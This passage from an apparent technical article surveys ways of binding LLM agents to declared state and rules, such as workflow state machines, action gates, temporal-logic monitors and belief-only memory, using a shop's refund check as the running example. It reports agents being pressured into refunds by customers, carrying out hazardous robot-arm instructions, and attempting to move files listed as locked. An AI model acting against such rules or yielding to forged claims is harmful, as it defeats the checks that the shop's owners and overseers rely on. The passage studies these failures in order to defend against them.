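| Verified | Refund the coat, $240 | Goes through | Closed |

In the second row, the shop keeps the money whatever led the model to propose the refund, including pressure from the customer. A customer who types "my identity is already verified" doesn't change the state, because only a result from the identity-check tool can. The state constrains refunds this way only if the agent has no other route to the payment system.

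### What the code does with the state

In some systems, the code only chooses what the model reads. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a state machine for answering questions from a database. The code lists the tables, then sends the model instructions for exploring them. Later states have their own instructions for writing a query, verifying the result and handling errors. A successful query moves the process to verification, and an error message moves it to error handling. The history stays in the prompt, and the model can still write any command in any state.

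With GPT-3.5 Turbo, StateFlow answered 63.7% of 1,034 questions correctly, compared with 50.7% for a ReAct agent, at about a fifth of the cost. Wu and colleagues rewrote ReAct's examples to follow a similar workflow, which raised its success rate to 57.7%. Describing the workflow in the prompt therefore produced about half of the gain, and running it in code produced the rest. With GPT-4 Turbo, the rewritten examples lowered ReAct's success rate from 60.2% to 57.9%, while StateFlow reached 69.3%. StateFlow's prompts were also shorter (400 tokens at most, against 2,043 for ReAct's original prompt), which could explain some of its advantage.

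*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds code that refuses actions taken out of order. Each action in a workflow lists the actions that must come before it. When booking a hospital appointment, for example, the agent must check that the department exists before it looks for free slots. Before the model chooses an action, the code shows it which ones are unavailable. If the model chooses one of these anyway, the code refuses it and returns feedback, and the model tries again. Messages can have prerequisites too, so the agent can't announce the result of a booking before it has called the booking tool.

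Shi and colleagues tested these controls separately, using simulated users who changed their minds, skipped steps or avoided questions. The table shows, for each of three datasets, the share of conversations in which the user's main request succeeded.

| Controls | In-house | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| Advice before the decision | 55.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Advice, then refusal | 57.3% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

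On two of the datasets, most of the gain came from advice the model could ignore, while on SGD nearly all of it came from refusals. These figures measure whether users got what they wanted, so they may understate the value of refusals, which directly stop forbidden actions.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, separated the rules from the workflow. Each rule names an action that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. In their format, the shop's rule might look like this:

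```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    Refund
check
    amount_at_least_20
    !identity_verified
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and each condition is a small function in ordinary code. This rule responds by asking a person, but a rule can also end the run, carry out a preset action, or return the problem to the model for another try.

Wang and colleagues tried such rules on an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so this result applies to hazards that somebody has anticipated. In a test on risky programming requests, their rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of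 which the researchers judged harmless on inspection.

### Rules about the order of actions

Many procedures depend on what came earlier, so a rule has to cover a sequence of actions. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or eventually. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness adds it to the record of past calls and checks whether the extended record definitely breaks a rule. If it does, the call doesn't run.

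Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures requiring 2 to 50 calls. In one version, the harness blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. In a stricter version, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each score is the share of rules the agent satisfied, weighted by importance.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End after three violations |
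|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five models, and the models rarely repeated a blocked call. The two models that got slightly worse had the highest scores without enforcement. The stricter version, which ends the run, gave three models their lowest score because the agent can't then correct its mistake or make the remaining calls the procedure requires.

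A harness can also apply the rules earlier, while the model is generating the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) does this and reports 100% conformance on several benchmarks. The state then limits which calls the model can attempt as well as which ones are executed.

### What a refusal can't do

A gate can stop the agent from refunding the coat before the customer passes the check, but it can't make the agent issue the refund afterward. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved a general version of this limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next one would break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

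The proof relies on the fact that a monitor has to decide from the steps so far. If the rule is that no large refund may precede a passed identity check, a violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it, so the monitor can halt the agent just before it happens. But if the rule is that every verified customer eventually gets their refund, the monitor never reaches a point at which the agent has definitely broken it, because the agent could still send the refund next, however long it has delayed.

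A deadline creates such a point. If the refund is due within 24 hours, the monitor can detect when the agent has missed the deadline, but halting the agent then doesn't issue the refund. Schneider notes that these monitors also can't enforce some safety properties.

The same limit appears in the agent systems. AgentLTL can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, so it checks such rules after the run. On ALFWorld's household tasks, StateFlow kept its agent in a "pick" state until the agent had found the right object. StateFlow succeeded on 83.3% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for ReAct, but most of its failed runs ended in that state. When PushBench's controller blocked agents from finishing early, many of them just repeated old work.

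Code can take actions as well as refuse them. The shop's harness could issue the coat refund as soon as the check passes, and an AgentSpec rule can carry out a preset action. The harness then does part of the agent's job, so the builder has to know in advance which part.

Schneider also points out that enforcing a stricter rule enforces any looser one, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. A gate that refuses all refunds would satisfy the shop's rule about identity checks but would also block every legitimate refund.

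### Acting from a written belief alone

The alternative is to leave the agent free to act but take away its history. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, call the model twice on each step:

```
new belief = model(instructions, old belief, last action, last result)
action     = model(instructions, new belief)
```

The belief is a short text stating what the agent has learned so far. In a word-guessing game, it might list the letters the agent has ruled out. The model chooses its next guess without access to its earlier guesses or the feedback on them.

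Lidayan and colleagues compared keeping only the model's written beliefs with keeping the full history in three guessing games, a code-breaking puzzle and a customer-service task. With beliefs alone, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that wrote beliefs and kept the history generally did better, so the loss seems to come from removing the history, not from writing beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues report that Cassano and Rush found a similar gap in 2026 for agents trained to write such summaries.

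The model often left something useful out of its beliefs, drew a wrong conclusion from new feedback, or recorded events that had never happened. The error carried over into later beliefs. The model sometimes corrected it after seeing a contradictory result, but by then the agent had wasted turns. An agent with the full history could have caught the error sooner by rechecking the evidence.

In return, the prompts were much shorter. After 20 steps, the beliefs averaged 21% of the length of the full history for DeepSeek V3 and 52% for Gemini, which in some games copied down every answer it received. DeepSeek R1 also wrote 24% less reasoning per step in total, even though it had to update its belief as well as choose an action.

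Training can close much of the gap between using beliefs alone and using the full history. Lidayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a code-guessing game, where it averaged 9.7 wrong guesses with the full history and 10.8 with beliefs alone. They then added a reward for accurate beliefs, using a program to work out from the history which characters were still possible in each position. Wrong guesses fell to 9.0, and the agent needed 60% less memory than with the full history. On a collaborative programming task, rewarding informative beliefs raised the share of tests passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, still below the 51.9% with the full history.

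Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to carry forward a single passage that combined its memory with its reasoning. They gave agents several questions to research at once and counted how many they answered correctly on average:

| Agent | 2 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.73 | 0.57 | 3,840 |
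| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, latest state only | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| MEM1 (7B, trained) | 0.71 | 1.97 | 1,040 |

On the longest tasks, dropping the history helped the 7B model even without special training. But it cut GPT-4o's average score in a simulated online store from 25.5 to 13.8. MEM1 has a large lead over the 14B model partly because it was trained on this kind of task. Lidayan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same 7B model as a belief-based agent and as a full-history agent. With 16 questions, the two did about equally well, but the belief-based agent used one-thirteenth of the memory.

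With its history removed, MEM1's agent also couldn't check how many turns it had used, so the harness had to display the number remaining.

### Necessary, but not necessarily true or obeyed

In the causal graph from earlier, removing the history from the prompt deletes the direct arrow from the history to the action. Suppose one customer has passed the identity check and another hasn't, but both status blocks contain `identity_verified = true`, which is wrong for the second customer. If everything else in the two blocks matches, the model receives the same prompt for both customers and will refund them at the same rate. The state therefore governs the refund, if it has any influence on it.

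The flag's value may still be wrong. If the prompt includes the history, the agent might notice that no check took place, as the mixed agent in the worked example did in most cases. Leaving out the history gives the declared state the most control over the agent's actions, but it also makes errors in that state hardest to detect, because nothing else in the prompt contradicts a forged `true`.

The agent may also read a correct value and act against it. Qwen3-8B tried to move files that an accurate table listed as locked, although the history in the prompt agreed with the table. Conflicting evidence therefore can't explain those attempts, and deleting the history probably wouldn't have prevented them. A team that wants the agent to both depend on the flag and obey it would still need a gate that blocks forbidden actions.

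### Reminders and training

Weaker measures leave the final choice to the model. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) introduces ToolPulse, a system that watches for problems such as repeated failed calls. In one run, after an agent had issued the same search three times in a row, ToolPulse added a reminder to the search result, and the agent switched to running tests.

Yang and colleagues ran three models on 90 software bugs, unaided or with one of four kinds of assistance, for a total of 1,350 runs. When ToolPulse correctly detected that an agent was stuck in an unproductive sequence, the agent made a real change of approach in 61.6% to 90.9% of cases. Some of those agents would presumably have changed course anyway. Short reminders had the best overall response rate, and longer advice sometimes did worse. The share of bugs fixed stayed close to the unaided share,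 so changing an agent's behavior didn't reliably improve its results.

Feedback can also report a fact and let the agent decide how to respond. Yang and colleagues describe Outcome Monitors, a system that handles tool results that look normal but break a stated requirement. It keeps the original result and adds a note identifying the broken requirement and the tools available for recovery. This suits cases where several responses are reasonable, but is less suitable for the $240 refund because a persistent customer can persuade an agent to ignore a warning, as happened in the airline test.

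A builder who can train the model can also reward it for compliance. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based half on their compliance score and half on correct answers and following a reference solution. On their full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Correct answers rose from 13% to 57% on the full benchmark and from 8% to 46% on two kinds of procedure left out of training. The trained model still broke many rules, and it never solved the procedures that combined nested loops with branches.

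That training rewards an agent for following a procedure, which is a different goal from teaching it to question a bad instruction or argument. Qwen3-8B became more resistant to wrong arguments after *Agentic Critical Training*, but only as a side effect of learning to choose better actions. A skeptical agent could resist a forged flag, but it might also resist a correct flag from an employee.

### What binding costs

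These designs respond differently when the flag is wrong:

| Design | Flag wrongly `false` | Flag wrongly `true` |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, with history in the prompt | The gate refuses a refund that is due, even if the agent knows the check passed | The gate permits the refund, but the agent may notice that no check took place |
| No gate, history removed | The agent probably asks for another check | The agent probably sends the money |
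| Reminder, with history in the prompt | The agent can overrule it | The agent can overrule it |

A gate that relies on a wrong record blocks actions it should allow, as happened in the procurement test, where false "done" marks ruined whole projects. The builder therefore needs a way to correct the record, such as letting an employee rerun the identity check.

Someone also has to write the rules in advance. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the robotic arm. Of the cases those rules flagged, 95.6% were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. AgentLTL's rules also stay fixed during a run. If a customer has no orders, for example, the procedure can't drop a later step unless somebody foresaw that case. Users often left the expected path in FlowAgent's conversations. When they did, GPT-4o's success on the in-house dataset fell from 67.7% to 32.0%, although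 it fell further, to about 18%, when the workflow was only described in the prompt.

Blocking an action at the wrong moment can also do harm. If the agent has already marked the coat as returned when the gate blocks the refund, the shop's records no longer match what happened. Elkoussy and Perez caution that the right response depends on the task, and may be to block the action, warn, undo earlier steps or call in a person.

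Conditions that depend on judgment are the hardest to enforce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that standard temporal logics treat a rule as either satisfied or not. An identity check fits that format because a tool returns a clear result. It is harder to express a rule that depends on whether a customer's angry message amounts to a refund request in that format, and a flag such as `refund_requested = true` would only record a model's interpretation of the message.

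Putting such readings into a formula doesn't make them more reliable. In *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), code chose an agent's next action by scoring five options, such as searching again or stopping. The scores depended partly on the model's own estimates of what each action would gain and how uncertain it was. On 200 research questions, this agent scored 0.236 for answer quality, below ReAct's 0.266, and used more than twice as many tokens. The uncertainty estimates had almost no correlation with answer quality (0.013).

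Given these limits, the shop can let the model decide what the customer is asking for and have code check the amount, the identity result and the number of refunds already issued. The model could still misread a message and trigger an unwanted refund, but not a large one to an unverified customer.
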